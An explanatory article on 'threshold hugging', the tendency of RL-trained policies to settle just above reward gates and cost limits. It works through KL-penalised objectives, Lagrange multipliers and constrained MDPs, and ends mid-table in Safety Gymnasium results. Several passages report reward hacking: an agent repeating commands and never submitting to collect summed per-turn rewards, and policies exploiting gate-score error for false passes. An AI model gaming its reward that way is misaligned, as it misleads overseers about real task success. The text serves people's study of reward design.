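# Threshold hugging: why trained policies settle just above a reward cutoff

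## What is a reward gate, and what does it mean to settle just above one?

A reward gate is a rule in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and feedback. The rule gives the system one reward only if another score reaches a cutoff. For example, a developer might reward a chatbot for helpful replies only when their safety score is at least 0.7. Threshold hugging means that the trained system's scores cluster at or just above the cutoff, or that their average settles there. The phrase is not an established technical term, so much of the evidence about it comes from research on other questions.

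### Policies, rewards and drift

Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy, a rule that gives a probability to each possible output or action. For a language model, the outputs are pieces of text and the policy is the model itself. Training samples some outputs, assigns each a number called the reward, and changes the policy so that outputs with high rewards become more probable.

Sometimes a program can compute the reward, for instance by running a unit test on a piece of code. A program can't check helpfulness this way, so for tasks like that developers train a second model, called a reward model, on human judgements and use its score as the reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a reward model as only a proxy for human preference, so if training optimizes too hard for its score, the policy may produce text that scores well but that people do not prefer.

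One common safeguard is a penalty for drifting away from the reference policy, a frozen copy of the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai and colleagues subtract a small amount from the reward at every token (a word or part of a word), equal to β · log(π / π_ref), where π is the probability that the current policy gives the token, π_ref is the probability under the reference policy, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A token that training has made twice as likely therefore costs β times 0.69. Averaged over whole outputs, the log ratio is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions, and so people call this the KL penalty. The full objective is then

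maximise E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where y is an output, r(y) its reward, and E the average over outputs that the policy produces. The penalty matters for threshold hugging because it puts a price on movement. If a higher score brings no further reward, getting there still costs something.

### Gates, caps and limits on an average

Three arrangements can produce the pattern. They look alike on paper but constrain different things.

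A reward gate has this form:

r(y) = h(y) if s(y) ≥ τ, and 0 otherwise

Here s is the gate score, τ is the cutoff, and h is the gated reward, which the policy can earn only if its output passes the gate. The gate score may come from a program or from a learned model, called the gate model. For example, Meta used a learned safety score with a fixed cutoff to train its Llama 2 chat models. If the cutoff is 0.7, scores of 0.71 and 0.99 both pass, and only h affects the reward among outputs that pass.

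A reward cap involves a single score:

r(y) = min(s(y), τ)

A higher score earns more reward only up to the cutoff. Designers choose this when they do not care about improvement beyond that point or do not trust the score there.

A limit on an average leaves individual outputs alone and constrains the policy as a whole:

maximise E[r(y)] subject to E[c(y)] ≤ d

where c is a cost, such as harmfulness, and d is the cost limit. One can equally require that the average of a score stay above τ. The difference from a gate is large in practice. A policy that scores 0.4 on half its outputs and 1.0 on the other half meets an average requirement of 0.7 exactly, and fails a gate at 0.7 half the time.

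Some schemes are meant to cap reward but are formulated mathematically as a limit on its average. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) gives an example based on a 2023 method by Moskovitz and colleagues. The researchers first trained policies against a reward model with no KL penalty and plotted its scores against those of a "gold" model that stood in for true preference. The gold score rose and then fell. They repeated this several times, took the most conservative turning point as the target, and then trained a policy to reach that target while staying close to the reference policy. Past the target, more reward was more likely to do harm than good, so the training objective no longer encouraged it.

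### Why designers gate instead of adding

The obvious way to combine several goals is a weighted sum, but each term adds to the reward independently of the others, so a high score on an easy goal can make up for failure on an essential one.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards*, ran into this when training a small language model to repair software over many turns. The outcome reward was 10 for a patch that passed the tests, 0 for one that failed them, −1 for an empty patch and −2 for never submitting. Each turn could also earn 0.1 for a well-formed action, 0.1 for a tool call that ran, and 0.1 or 0.2 depending on the tool. If these per-turn rewards are summed over the fifteen turns allowed in training, a policy that runs valid shell commands to the end and never submits gets 6 − 2 = 4. Submitting a broken patch on the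 fifth turn gets only 2. A working patch would score far higher, but the model solved 0.2% of the test problems before reinforcement learning, so it almost never received that reward.

Under the plain sum, total reward rose throughout training while the share of tasks in which the model submitted anything fell from 47.6% to 1.4%. The model would often repeat the same file-search command until its turns ran out. Sun and colleagues then made the per-turn rewards conditional on a non-empty submission. The submission rate climbed to 93.8% after 75 training steps, but the share of problems solved stayed at 0.2%. The gate removed the reward for submitting nothing, which is a real gain, but it could not teach the model to solve problems when the outcome reward was too sparse to do so.

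Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, reports a similar failure with a search agent whose reward added correctness to four behavioural terms for things like grounding and sparing tool use. At step 1,000 the training reward was about 0.50, while exact-match accuracy on held-out questions had dropped from roughly 26.8% to 19.9%. Verma thinks new weights only move the problem, since the agent can still earn some mix of easy points without a right answer. These are one practitioner's runs on small models, but the reasoning does not depend on scale.

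*OpenReward* (2025) trained a model to judge long answers using search tools, and gave it tool-use rewards only when its final judgement was correct. Without this gate, the model searched too much, but rewarding only the final outcome made it search too little.

The most detailed recent example is a commercial one. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences*, trained the model that writes search answers on RedNote, a Chinese social media platform. They split their scores, all between 0 and 1, into bottom-line criteria, which an answer must meet to be usable at all (no invented facts, no self-contradiction, correct format), and behavioural criteria such as richness and brevity. The behavioural scores go into an ordinary weighted average, U, within which one can trade against another. The bottom-line scores s₁ to sₘ go into a factor B, and the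 reward is the product of the two:

R = B · U, where B = [(s₁ + δ)/(1 + δ) × … × (sₘ + δ)/(1 + δ)]^(1/m)

B is a geometric mean. Without δ, a single zero score would reduce the entire reward to zero. Wu and colleagues set δ to 0.01, which keeps the training signal stable when a score approaches zero. They chose this design to avoid what they call the "seesaw effect", in which a weighted sum lets the model raise easy scores, such as those that depend on length, at the expense of factual consistency.

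This gate is softer than the language of hard constraints suggests. The paper lists nine bottom-line criteria. An answer that scores 0 on one and 1 on the other eight gets B ≈ 0.60, so it keeps 60% of its behavioural reward despite failing a supposedly non-negotiable requirement. Two complete failures bring B down to about 0.36. The product is still much stricter than a plain average of the nine scores, which would take off only 11% for one failure.

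The evidence supports the gated design but is a little weaker than it looks. The gated model beat a weighted-sum version on avoiding hallucination (0.984 against 0.971) and on handling evidence (0.709 against 0.586), and was very slightly behind on basic answer quality. These scores come from the same reward system that supplied the training signal, although human experts who compared answers side by side also preferred the gated model. The weighted-sum model also finished ahead of the starting model on all three groups of bottom-line criteria, so the final scores don't show gains in one group coming at the expense of another. The evidence for that trade-off comes from the curves during training. The live test on RedNote users compared the gated model with the model before reinforcement learning, not with the weighted-sum model, so it doesn't show which design is better.

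OpenAI uses a simpler product in its "safe-completions" training, which it applied to GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, score each response for safety, s, and for helpfulness, h, both between 0 and 1, and set

r = h · s

A severe violation has s = 0 and earns nothing however helpful it is. Borderline violations get intermediate values, so extra helpfulness can make up for a lower safety score. A fully helpful response with s = 0.8 earns 0.8, more than a perfectly safe one with h = 0.7. In a controlled comparison, human reviewers rated the resulting model about as safe as one trained to refuse (0.90 against 0.87). They judged it more helpful 53% of the time, against 30% for the other model. This result supports the method as a whole, but it does not test whether multiplying the scores works better than adding them, because the other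 model had a different kind of safety training.

The product h · s also has no threshold τ. The policy settles wherever a further 1% gain in helpfulness would lower safety by about 1%. Threshold hugging in the strict sense requires a score at which the reward changes abruptly. Verma prefers smooth gates because a hard cutoff gives no signal for an answer that is almost right.

Some tasks need a hard gate. In *TEMPO*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) train models to "predict" past events using only information available at the time, so a single leaked fact from afterwards invalidates a prediction. Their training method compares several replies to the same prompt and rewards accuracy only when every reply in the group is free of leaks. Otherwise it grades the whole group on the number of leaked claims. They rejected a weighted sum partly because accuracy scores vary so much more than leak counts that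 the leak signal would disappear once the trainer rescaled the rewards. Leakage fell from 2–13% to 0.6–3.7%. Because the cutoff is zero leaks, no output can do better than the cutoff, so all passing outputs have the same gate score.

### The gate score and the true standard

The designer wants answers that are true, safe, or free of hindsight, but each of these gates checks only a number produced by a program or a model. A false pass is an output that the gate accepts even though it fails the designer's actual standard.

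The gap varies by criterion even within one system. Wu and colleagues checked their automated judges against expert labels and found 92.9% agreement on invented facts in an answer's opening sentence but only 78.2% on self-consistency. Training can widen the gap because it searches for outputs that score well, whether or not they are good. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) compared a proxy reward model with a gold one and found that optimising hard enough against the proxy eventually lowers the gold score. This is a form of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Zhang and Stadie anticipated a version of this in their gate. A reply that cites almost no evidence leaks almost nothing, so they multiplied the accuracy reward by scores for how much evidence a reply cites and how varied that evidence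 is.

### A sketch of threshold hugging

Suppose a gate requires a score of at least 0.7 before an output can earn reward for another quality, such as helpfulness, which gets harder to achieve as the gate score rises. The table uses invented numbers to show how 100 outputs might be distributed across gate scores before and after training.

| Gate score | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
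| below 0.4 | 13 | 0 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 18 | 1 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 24 | 2 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 20 | 5 |
| **cutoff: 0.7** | | |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 14 | 84 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 8 | 7 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 3 | 1 |

Training raises the pass rate from 25% to 92%, but nearly all the passing outputs now score in the first band above the cutoff. The number scoring 0.8 or more falls from 11 to 8, because scoring well above the cutoff adds no reward and makes outputs somewhat less helpful. A dashboard that shows only the pass rate would make the training look like a success.

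Settling just above 0.7 is not a fault if the score is exact and 0.7 is the standard, because the policy has done what the designer asked without adding more safety than required. If the score carries error, a small overestimate is enough to make an output scored 0.72 a false pass, and the band just above 0.7 now holds 84 outputs, up from 14.

A limit on the average score could produce a quite different table. Half the outputs might score 0.5 and half 0.9, for a mean of 0.7 with no outputs near it.

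## Why does the best policy end up at the cutoff?

In engineering design, the best solution usually sits at the edge of what the requirements allow. *Quantile-based optimization under uncertainties using adaptive Kriging surrogate models* (Moustapha, Sudret and colleagues, 2016) starts from this observation to find the lightest car-body structure that still meets its crash requirements. Any strength beyond the requirement adds mass that the designer could have removed. A reward gate creates the same kind of problem, with the gate score in place of strength and the gated reward in place of lightness.

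### The best single output

Suppose that a policy produces one output and can give it any gate score s between 0 and 1. The gated reward is h = 1 − s, so each gain in the gate score costs an equal amount of gated reward. The cutoff τ is 0.6, and a failing output earns −1:

r(s) = 1 − s if s ≥ 0.6, and −1 otherwise

An output that scores 0.7 earns 0.3, one that scores 0.6 earns 0.4, and one that scores 0.59 earns −1. The best choice is therefore s = 0.6 exactly.

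The size of the penalty matters less than it might seem. If failing paid 0, the best choice would still be 0.6. If failing paid 0.5, though, the policy would earn more by failing, because no passing output earns more than 0.4. A gate works as a constraint only if some passing output earns more than a failing one. When that holds, the problem is the same as

maximise 1 − s subject to s ≥ 0.6

The standard method for such problems replaces the constraint with a price, λ. The resulting expression is the Lagrangian:

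L(s, λ) = (1 − s) + λ · (s − 0.6)

Each unit of gate score above the cutoff now adds λ to the total, and each unit of shortfall subtracts λ. The Lagrange multiplier is the value of λ at which moving away from the cutoff in either direction brings no gain. Raising s by a small amount changes L by λ − 1 times that amount, so the multiplier here is 1. For any other smooth gated reward, the same calculation gives λ = −h′(τ), the rate at which the gated reward falls as the gate score passes the cutoff.

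The multiplier also measures how much the best reward changes when the cutoff moves. Lowering the cutoff from 0.60 to 0.59 raises the best reward from 0.40 to 0.41, a gain of 0.01, which is λ times the change. *Convex Optimization*, a standard textbook by Boyd and Vandenberghe, shows that this holds generally for small changes. For larger changes, the multiplier gives an upper bound on the gain from loosening the cutoff and a lower bound on the loss from tightening it. For example, if h = 1 − s², the multiplier at 0.6 is 1.2, which predicts a change of 0.12 when the cutoff moves by 0.1. Loosening the cutoff by that amount raises the best reward by only 0.11, and tightening it lowers the best reward by 0.13.

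### Complementary slackness

A cutoff does not always affect the solution. Suppose the gated reward is h = 1 − (s − 0.8)², which peaks at a gate score of 0.8. With the cutoff at 0.6, the best output scores 0.8, well above the cutoff. Moving the cutoff to 0.5 or 0.7 would not change the best output, so the cutoff's multiplier is zero. If the cutoff is 0.9, the best output scores exactly 0.9 and the multiplier is 0.2.

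Complementary slackness covers both cases with one equation:

λ · (s − τ) = 0

At least one of the two factors has to be zero, so either the output sits exactly at the cutoff or the multiplier is zero. Economists call the multiplier a shadow price, and the lecture notes *Shadow Prices and Lagrangian Duality* introduce it with a firm that produces several goods. A firm with steel left over at the end of every month would pay nothing for the right to buy more, but one that runs out would pay something, and that amount is the shadow price of steel.

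The proof is short. Let V be the best reward that the constraint allows, s* the score that achieves it and λ* the multiplier. For well-behaved problems, including all of those above, the best value of L at the price λ* is also V. Then

V = max L(s, λ*) ≥ L(s*, λ*) = h(s*) + λ* · (s* − τ) ≥ h(s*) = V

The chain begins and ends with V, so both inequalities must be equalities. The equality on the right holds only if λ* · (s* − τ) is zero.

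Replacing a gate with a weighted sum can change the resulting policy, even when the weight λ is exactly right. In the first example, the Lagrangian at λ = 1 equals 0.4 for every value of s, so a policy trained on it could settle anywhere. At λ = 0.99 the best s is 0, and at λ = 1.01 it is 1. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post on reinforcement learning under constraints, explains that the solution of the constrained problem is one of the policies that maximise the weighted sum, but there may be infinitely many others, most of them wrong. This problem goes away when the reward is curved. For example, with h = 1 − s² and λ = 1.2, the Lagrangian has a single peak at s = 0.6. In language-model training, a KL penalty supplies this kind of curvature.

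### From one output to a whole distribution

A real policy spreads its probability over many outputs. When the training objective includes the KL penalty, the best policy has an exact formula:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here β is the weight of the penalty and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each additional β of reward makes an output e ≈ 2.7 times as likely, relative to the reference policy. With β = 0.05, an extra 0.05 of reward multiplies an output's probability by 2.7 and an extra 0.1 by 7.4.

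The proof takes three steps. Taking logarithms in the formula and rearranging gives r(y) = β · log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β · log Z. Putting this into the training objective for any policy q, the terms that contain π_ref cancel, which leaves

E_q[r] − β · KL(q ‖ π_ref) = β · log Z − β · KL(q ‖ π*)

The first term on the right does not depend on q. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when q equals π*, so π* is the only best policy. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives this argument and credits the result to Levine (2018). Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, extends it to continuous quantities such as scores. He traces the formula back through control theory to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics, and remarks that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

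Now apply the formula to the gate. The gate and the gated reward in the example depend only on s, so all outputs with the same gate score gain or lose probability by the same factor, and the formula works directly on the distribution of scores. Suppose that the reference policy's scores are uniform between 0 and 1, so that it fails the gate 60% of the time, and let β be 0.05. Above the cutoff, the density of scores under the best policy is proportional to

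exp((1 − s)/0.05) = exp(20 · (1 − s))

The density at a score of 0.65 is 37% of its value at the cutoff, falling to 14% at 0.7 and 2% at 0.8. This is an exponential distribution that starts at the cutoff of 0.6, with a mean 1/20, or 0.05, above it. About 63% of outputs score within 0.05 of the cutoff and 86% within 0.1. Fewer than one in a hundred billion fail. If the reward for failing were 0 instead of −1, about 0.4% would fail.

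Moving closer to the cutoff would increase the gated reward, but it would increase the KL penalty by more. The table compares the best policy with a looser and a tighter one, all starting from the same uniform reference.

| Distribution of gate scores | Mean gated reward | KL penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0.6 to 1 | 0.200 | 0.046 | 0.154 |
| Best policy (exponential from 0.6) | 0.350 | 0.100 | 0.250 |
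| Uniform from 0.60 to 0.61 | 0.395 | 0.230 | 0.165 |

The width of the pile follows a simple rule. If the gated reward falls by k for each unit of gate score, the density above the cutoff is proportional to exp(−k · (s − τ)/β), and the mean excess is

width = β / k

In the example, k is 1. Doubling k, so that each unit of safety reduces helpfulness twice as much, would halve the width to 0.025, and halving k would double the width to 0.1. A weaker KL penalty also narrows the pile. With no penalty, the width is zero and the best policy puts all its probability on outputs at the cutoff, which is the one-output solution again. A strong penalty can mostly remove the pile. With β = 1, the density hardly falls between 0.6 and 1, and 31% of outputs fail the gate even though every failing output gets at least 1 less reward than any passing output.

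The rule assumes that the reference policy is roughly flat over the width of the pile. If the reference density falls as exp(−a · s), outputs far above the cutoff are already rare, and the width shrinks to 1/(k/β + a). In the example, a = 10 would reduce the width from 0.05 to 0.033. If the reference density instead grew faster than exp(20 · s), it would outweigh the pull of the gated reward, and the trained policy's scores would bunch near 1 instead of just above the cutoff.

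The trade-off k differs from prompt to prompt, so a developer's histogram over many prompts would combine narrow piles, from requests where safety greatly reduces helpfulness, with broad ones, from requests where it reduces helpfulness only a little. The formula also describes the optimum, which a training run only approaches.

### What changes under a reward cap

A reward cap in place of the gate makes the reward min(s, 0.6). This example keeps β at 0.05 and assumes a reference policy whose score density is proportional to exp(−10s), so only 0.24% of its outputs score 0.6 or higher.

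The reference density falls as exp(−10s). Below the cutoff, the reward multiplies it by exp(20s), so the trained policy's density rises as exp(10s). Above the cutoff, the reward is constant, so the density falls at the same rate as the reference density. The trained policy's density therefore peaks at the cutoff, 0.6. About 64% of outputs lie within 0.1 of the cutoff, but half of all outputs fall short of it.

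The same reference policy trained against the gate would score below the cutoff less than once in a billion outputs, because reward drops sharply just below the cutoff under the gate but declines gradually under the cap. Under the gate, an output that scores 0.59 earns −1 while one at 0.60 earns 0.4, and at β = 0.05 that gap makes the passing output more than a trillion times as likely, relative to the reference. Under the cap, the output at 0.59 loses only 0.01 of reward and keeps about 82% of the relative probability of one at 0.60. A designer who caps the reward at 0.6 to get outputs that score at least 0.6 should expect about half of them to score below that in a case like this.

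For a cap to produce a peak, something must also make higher scores less likely, and here the only candidate is their rarity under the reference policy. With a uniform reference, the density rises up to the cutoff and then stays level, so 89% of outputs score above 0.6, spread evenly up to 1. The KL penalty must be weak enough too, so that the reward can outweigh the rarity of high scores. At β = 0.2, the reward raises the density by only exp(5s), while the reference declines as exp(−10s), so the peak stays at zero and only 2.5% of outputs reach the cutoff.

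### When the requirement applies to an average

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, combine the KL penalty with a limit on the average cost. The best policy again has the exponential form, with the cost priced into the reward:

π_λ(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp((r(y) − λ · c(y))/β)

As λ rises, the average cost falls at a rate of 1/β times the variance of the cost, averaged over prompts, for as long as costs vary at all. If the average cost at λ = 0 is already within the limit, λ stays at zero. Otherwise, because the average cost only falls as λ rises, bisection can find the λ at which it equals the limit exactly. These are the two cases of complementary slackness, applied to a whole policy.

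In the running example, suppose the average gate score must be at least 0.6, with the same uniform reference, the same gated reward 1 − s and β = 0.05. With the cost defined as 1 − s, this is a cost limit of 0.4. The average gate score is 0.05 at λ = 0, 0.50 at λ = 1 and 0.66 at λ = 1.1. The search ends at λ ≈ 1.06, where the average is 0.60. Here λ = 1 determines a single policy, which it did not do in the single-output problem, and nearby values of λ give nearby policies.

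Chittepu and colleagues use this to steer a model without changing its weights. They estimate λ from a small set of prompts with several sampled responses to each, then use r − λ · c to choose among the model's outputs. The link between λ and the average cost limit is exact only in theory, and only for methods that score complete responses. For methods that adjust one token at a time, λ is only a well-motivated setting. A λ estimated from one set of prompts may also miss the limit on others.

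### Policies that act over many steps

A robot or a software agent makes a series of decisions, and each one changes the situation in which it makes the next. The usual model for this under a safety limit is a constrained Markov decision process. It consists of

- a set of states x and a set of actions a;
- the probability of moving to each next state after taking action a in state x;
- a reward r(x, a) and a cost c(x, a) for each step;
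- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later steps count for less;
- a distribution of starting states and a cost limit d.

A stationary policy π chooses actions with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Its expected discounted total reward is J_r(π), and its expected discounted total cost is J_c(π). The task is to maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d.

*Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under three conditions, every best policy within a cost limit d has an expected cost of exactly d. The conditions are that there are finitely many states and actions, that at least one stationary policy stays within the limit, and that every policy with the highest possible reward, ignoring cost, exceeds the limit.

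The proof relies on the occupancy measure, which records how a policy divides its discounted time between states and actions:

ρ_π(x, a) = (1 − γ) · Σ_t γ^t · Pr(state x and action a at step t)

The factor 1 − γ makes the entries add up to 1. Total reward and total cost are awkward functions of a policy, since changing what it does in one state changes how often it visits all the others. In terms of the occupancy measure they become simple weighted sums:

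J_r(π) = Σ ρ_π(x, a) · r(x, a) / (1 − γ)

and likewise for the cost. The possible occupancy measures are exactly those non-negative tables in which the time spent in each state equals the time due to starting there plus the time due to arriving from elsewhere. These balance conditions are linear, so any weighted average of two valid tables is also valid. One can picture the average as tossing a biased coin at the start of each episode and following one policy or the other to the end. Dividing ρ(x, a) by the total for state x then gives a stationary policy with the same occupancy measure, and hence the same reward and cost, without the coin. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* works through these steps. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (2021) credits Altman's 1999 book on constrained Markov decision processes with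 the result that one can solve the whole problem as a linear program over occupancy measures and then recover a best policy from the solution.

Now suppose that the theorem is false, so that some best policy π* within the limit has a cost strictly below d. Let π_r be a policy with the highest possible reward ignoring cost. By assumption its cost is above d. Its reward must be strictly higher than that of π*, because otherwise π* would itself have the highest possible reward while staying within the limit, which the theorem's conditions rule out. Mix the two occupancy measures, giving weight w to π_r. The mixture's reward and cost are

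(1 − w) · J_r(π*) + w · J_r(π_r) and (1 − w) · J_c(π*) + w · J_c(π_r)

For any w above zero, the reward is higher than that of π*. The cost stays within the limit as long as w is at most (d − J_c(π*)) / (J_c(π_r) − J_c(π*)), which is positive. So some policy within the limit has a higher reward than π*, which contradicts the assumption that π* is the best such policy and proves the theorem.

As an invented example, suppose the cost limit is 25. A cautious policy has a cost of 15 and a reward of 10, and the best unconstrained policy has a cost of 65 and a reward of 30. A mixture of the two can give the unconstrained policy a weight of at most (25 − 15)/(65 − 15) = 0.2. At that weight, the mixture has a cost of exactly 25 and a reward of 14. The cautious policy was 10 units below the cost limit, and using those units raised the reward by 4.

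Complementary slackness also gives this result. If the multiplier on the cost limit were zero, a best policy within the limit would also be a best policy overall, which the theorem assumes is impossible. The multiplier must therefore be positive, so the cost must equal d.

The mixing argument also applies in other settings where the average cost is linear in the mixture and the objective is concave, meaning that a mixture does at least as well as the weighted average of its parts. Expected reward minus a KL penalty is concave, so the best policy for a language model trained under an average cost limit is also at the limit, provided that its best policy without the limit would exceed it. If there are several cost limits, the same argument shows only that the best policy is exactly at one or more of them, and it may be below the others.

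### When the best policy stays away from the cutoff

All of these results require the cutoff to exclude outputs that would earn a higher gated reward. If the gated reward rises with the gate score, the best single output has a gate score of 1 and the cutoff is irrelevant. If the gated reward does not depend on the gate score, the trained policy loses its failing outputs and keeps the shape of the reference distribution above the cutoff. For many ordinary requests, such as a recipe or a translation, the most helpful answer is also a safe one, so these requests should add little to any cluster of outputs just above the cutoff.

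The two scores can also conflict without the cutoff mattering, as in the earlier example where the gated reward peaked at 0.8 and the cutoff was 0.6. Under a KL penalty, whether the cutoff matters can depend on the strength of the penalty. The earlier example with a uniform reference and a gated reward of 1 − s shows this if the average gate score must be at least 0.4. With β = 1, the policy that ignores this requirement averages 0.42 because the penalty keeps it near the reference. It already meets the requirement, so the multiplier is zero. With β = 0.05, the policy that ignores the requirement would average 0.05, so the requirement binds and the best policy that satisfies it averages exactly 0.4. A designer could therefore see no hugging in a training run with a strong penalty and a lot in a run with a weak one, even with the same rewards and cutoff.

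The boundary theorem also assumes that the policy can be any stationary policy, including one that chooses at random. Without a limit on a second score, some best policy is always deterministic, but with a limit, the best policy may have to be random. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives an example with two states, left and right, in which only the first step counts. Starting on the right earns 1 on both the main reward and a second score, whose average has to be at least 0. On the left, the policy can stay and earn 0 on both, or move right and earn 1 in reward but −1 on the second score. If the process starts on the left 80% of the time, a policy that always moves averages −0.6 on the second score, which breaks the limit. One that never moves averages 0.2 on both. The best policy moves on a quarter of the starts on the left, for a reward of 0.4 and a second score of exactly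 0. The best deterministic policy never moves, so it earns half that reward and ends up 0.2 above the boundary.

Coarse scores have a similar effect on a gate. If the cutoff is 0.6 and a judge model can award only 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, outputs pile up at 0.75. This might look like a healthy margin in a histogram, but the policy is still earning the lowest score that passes.

Fan and colleagues show that if a neural network can match the best reward available to any stationary policy within the limit, then all of its best settings also lie on the boundary. Training may not find them, because reward and cost are not concave in the network's weights and training can stop at a point that is only locally good. In their one-task experiment, two existing algorithms settled well inside the limit.

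What a policy loses by stopping early depends on the direction in which reward and cost increase. Let g_r and g_c be the gradients of expected reward and expected cost with respect to the weights. Near the limit, a small step that uses up one more unit of cost by moving along g_c changes the reward by about

⟨g_r, g_c⟩ / ‖g_c‖²

where the numerator is the inner product of the two gradients. At a best policy on the boundary, this ratio equals the Lagrange multiplier. If it is 0.5 and the policy has 2 units of cost left, using half of them gains about 0.5 in reward. If the ratio is zero or negative, moving along the cost gradient gains nothing, and a policy can rest inside the limit with no local reason to leave.

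## Do policies in simulated control tasks finish at their cost limit?

Policies often finish at their cost limit, though less reliably than the theory suggests. The boundary theorem describes the best policy, which a training run may not reach. The most direct measurements come from safe reinforcement learning, where researchers train policies under an explicit cost limit and report the final cost.

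### The standard test

Much of this research uses simulated tasks like those in OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019). A simulated robot moves around an area and earns reward for reaching a series of goals, pressing the right buttons or pushing a box to a target. The area contains things to avoid, such as marked zones on the floor, fragile vases and moving obstacles. By default, each time step has a cost of 1 if the robot is doing something unsafe and 0 otherwise. The layout changes randomly at the start of each episode (one run of the task), so a policy can't memorise a safe route.

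Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use the constrained Markov decision process described earlier, but sum reward and cost over an episode without discounting later steps. A limit of d = 25 therefore allows an average of 25 unsafe steps per episode. In Safety Gym, the designer chooses d. A later benchmark, Safety Gymnasium, also has locomotion tasks, in which simulated bodies earn reward for moving forward and incur cost for moving too fast.

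### How training adjusts the price of cost

The usual approach is a Lagrangian method. It trains the policy on reward minus λ times cost, and after each batch of episodes it adjusts the multiplier λ:

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (J_c − d))

Here J_c is the average cost in the batch and η is a step size. The penalty weight on cost rises when the policy is over the limit and falls when it is under, but never goes below zero.

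The multiplier λ lags behind the policy, which makes the cost swing around the limit. In an invented example, a policy trained with a fixed λ eventually settles at a cost of 65 − 40λ, so λ = 1 meets a limit of 25 exactly. Each round of training moves the cost a fifth of the way towards the level for the current λ, and η is 0.01.

| Round | Cost | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65 | 0 |
| 3 | 56 | 1.17 |
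| 7 | 23 | 1.93 |
| 11 | 5 | 1.49 |
| 18 | 26 | 0.54 |
| 22 | 35 | 0.76 |

The penalty weight passes its correct value by round 3, but it keeps rising because the cost is still 56, above the limit. By the time the cost drops below the limit, the weight is almost twice its correct value, and the cost keeps falling to 5. The weight then falls too far, and the cost rises back over the limit. The swings shrink, and the cost eventually settles at 25.

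Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised this as a familiar problem in control engineering. The multiplier adds up past violations, which engineers call integral control, and a poorly tuned integral controller oscillates, with the controlled quantity a quarter of a cycle out of step with the controller. Their remedy adds two terms to the multiplier, one proportional to the current excess cost and the other responsive to its trend. In the example, adding 0.02 to the multiplier for each unit of current excess (and subtracting it for each unit of slack) keeps the cost from falling below about 19 and the next peak under 26.

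These swings barely show in the average over a whole run. As long as the price never reaches zero, the update rule makes the total excess cost equal to the change in price divided by η. In the example without the extra term, the price goes from 0 to about 1 over 200 rounds, so the average cost is 25 + 1/(0.01 × 200) = 25.5, even though the cost ranged from 5 to 65.

*Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes the same cancellation. When violations are summed across episodes, a policy under the limit in one episode can offset a policy over it in another. A stricter measure, hard violation, adds up only the positive excesses. In the example, it averages about 1.4 per round instead of 0.5. The strictest standard allows no violation by any policy used during training. Algorithms that guarantee this usually need a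 known safe policy to start from. They also add an allowance for estimation error to the cost, which keeps their early policies inside the limit.

### Early results

Ray and colleagues tested Lagrangian versions of two standard training algorithms, PPO and TRPO, on 18 Safety Gym tasks. They measured how far each policy's cost exceeded the limit, relative to the excess of a PPO policy trained with no limit. The excess was 2.6% of that baseline for PPO-Lagrangian and 1.8% for TRPO-Lagrangian, but they earned only 24% and 33% of the unconstrained policy's reward.

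These figures show that the policies finished near or below the limit, but they don't distinguish between the two. The violation measure is zero for any cost under the limit, so a policy with a cost of 24 gets the same score as one with a cost of 5.

An older method did much worse. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), or CPO, does without a slowly changing price. At each update it approximates reward and cost as straight lines and solves

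maximise ⟨g_r, Δ⟩ subject to (J_c − d) + ⟨g_c, Δ⟩ ≤ 0 and Δᵀ H Δ ≤ δ

where Δ is the change in the policy's weights, g_r and g_c are the gradients of reward and cost, and the last condition keeps the new policy close to the old one. If no small step can bring the cost within the limit, the update simply reduces cost. CPO kept 78% of the unconstrained reward in Ray and colleagues' tests, but also 59% of the excess cost. Its limit applies to a predicted cost, and errors in the prediction can leave the true cost on the wrong side.

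### Final costs in a 2026 comparison

The best recent numbers come from *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026), which tested twelve methods on nine Safety Gymnasium tasks, each with a cost limit of 25. Its own method, also called CSPO, is a Lagrangian method with an extra penalty that applies only when the cost is over the limit and is weaker where the cost responds sharply to small changes in the weights. The table gives final costs for CSPO and four other methods. C-TRPO restricts each update to policies that it estimates to be safe, and EPO uses a learned penalty on excess cost.

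| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | PID Lagrangian | CSPO | C-TRPO | EPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Locomotion* | | | | | |
| Ant | 24.3 | 25.3 | 24.5 | 18.0 | 13.9 |
| Humanoid | 25.5 | 26.4 | 18.0 | 15.9 | 13.1 |
| HalfCheetah | 24.6 | 24.2 | 15.5 | 15.3 | 10.9 |
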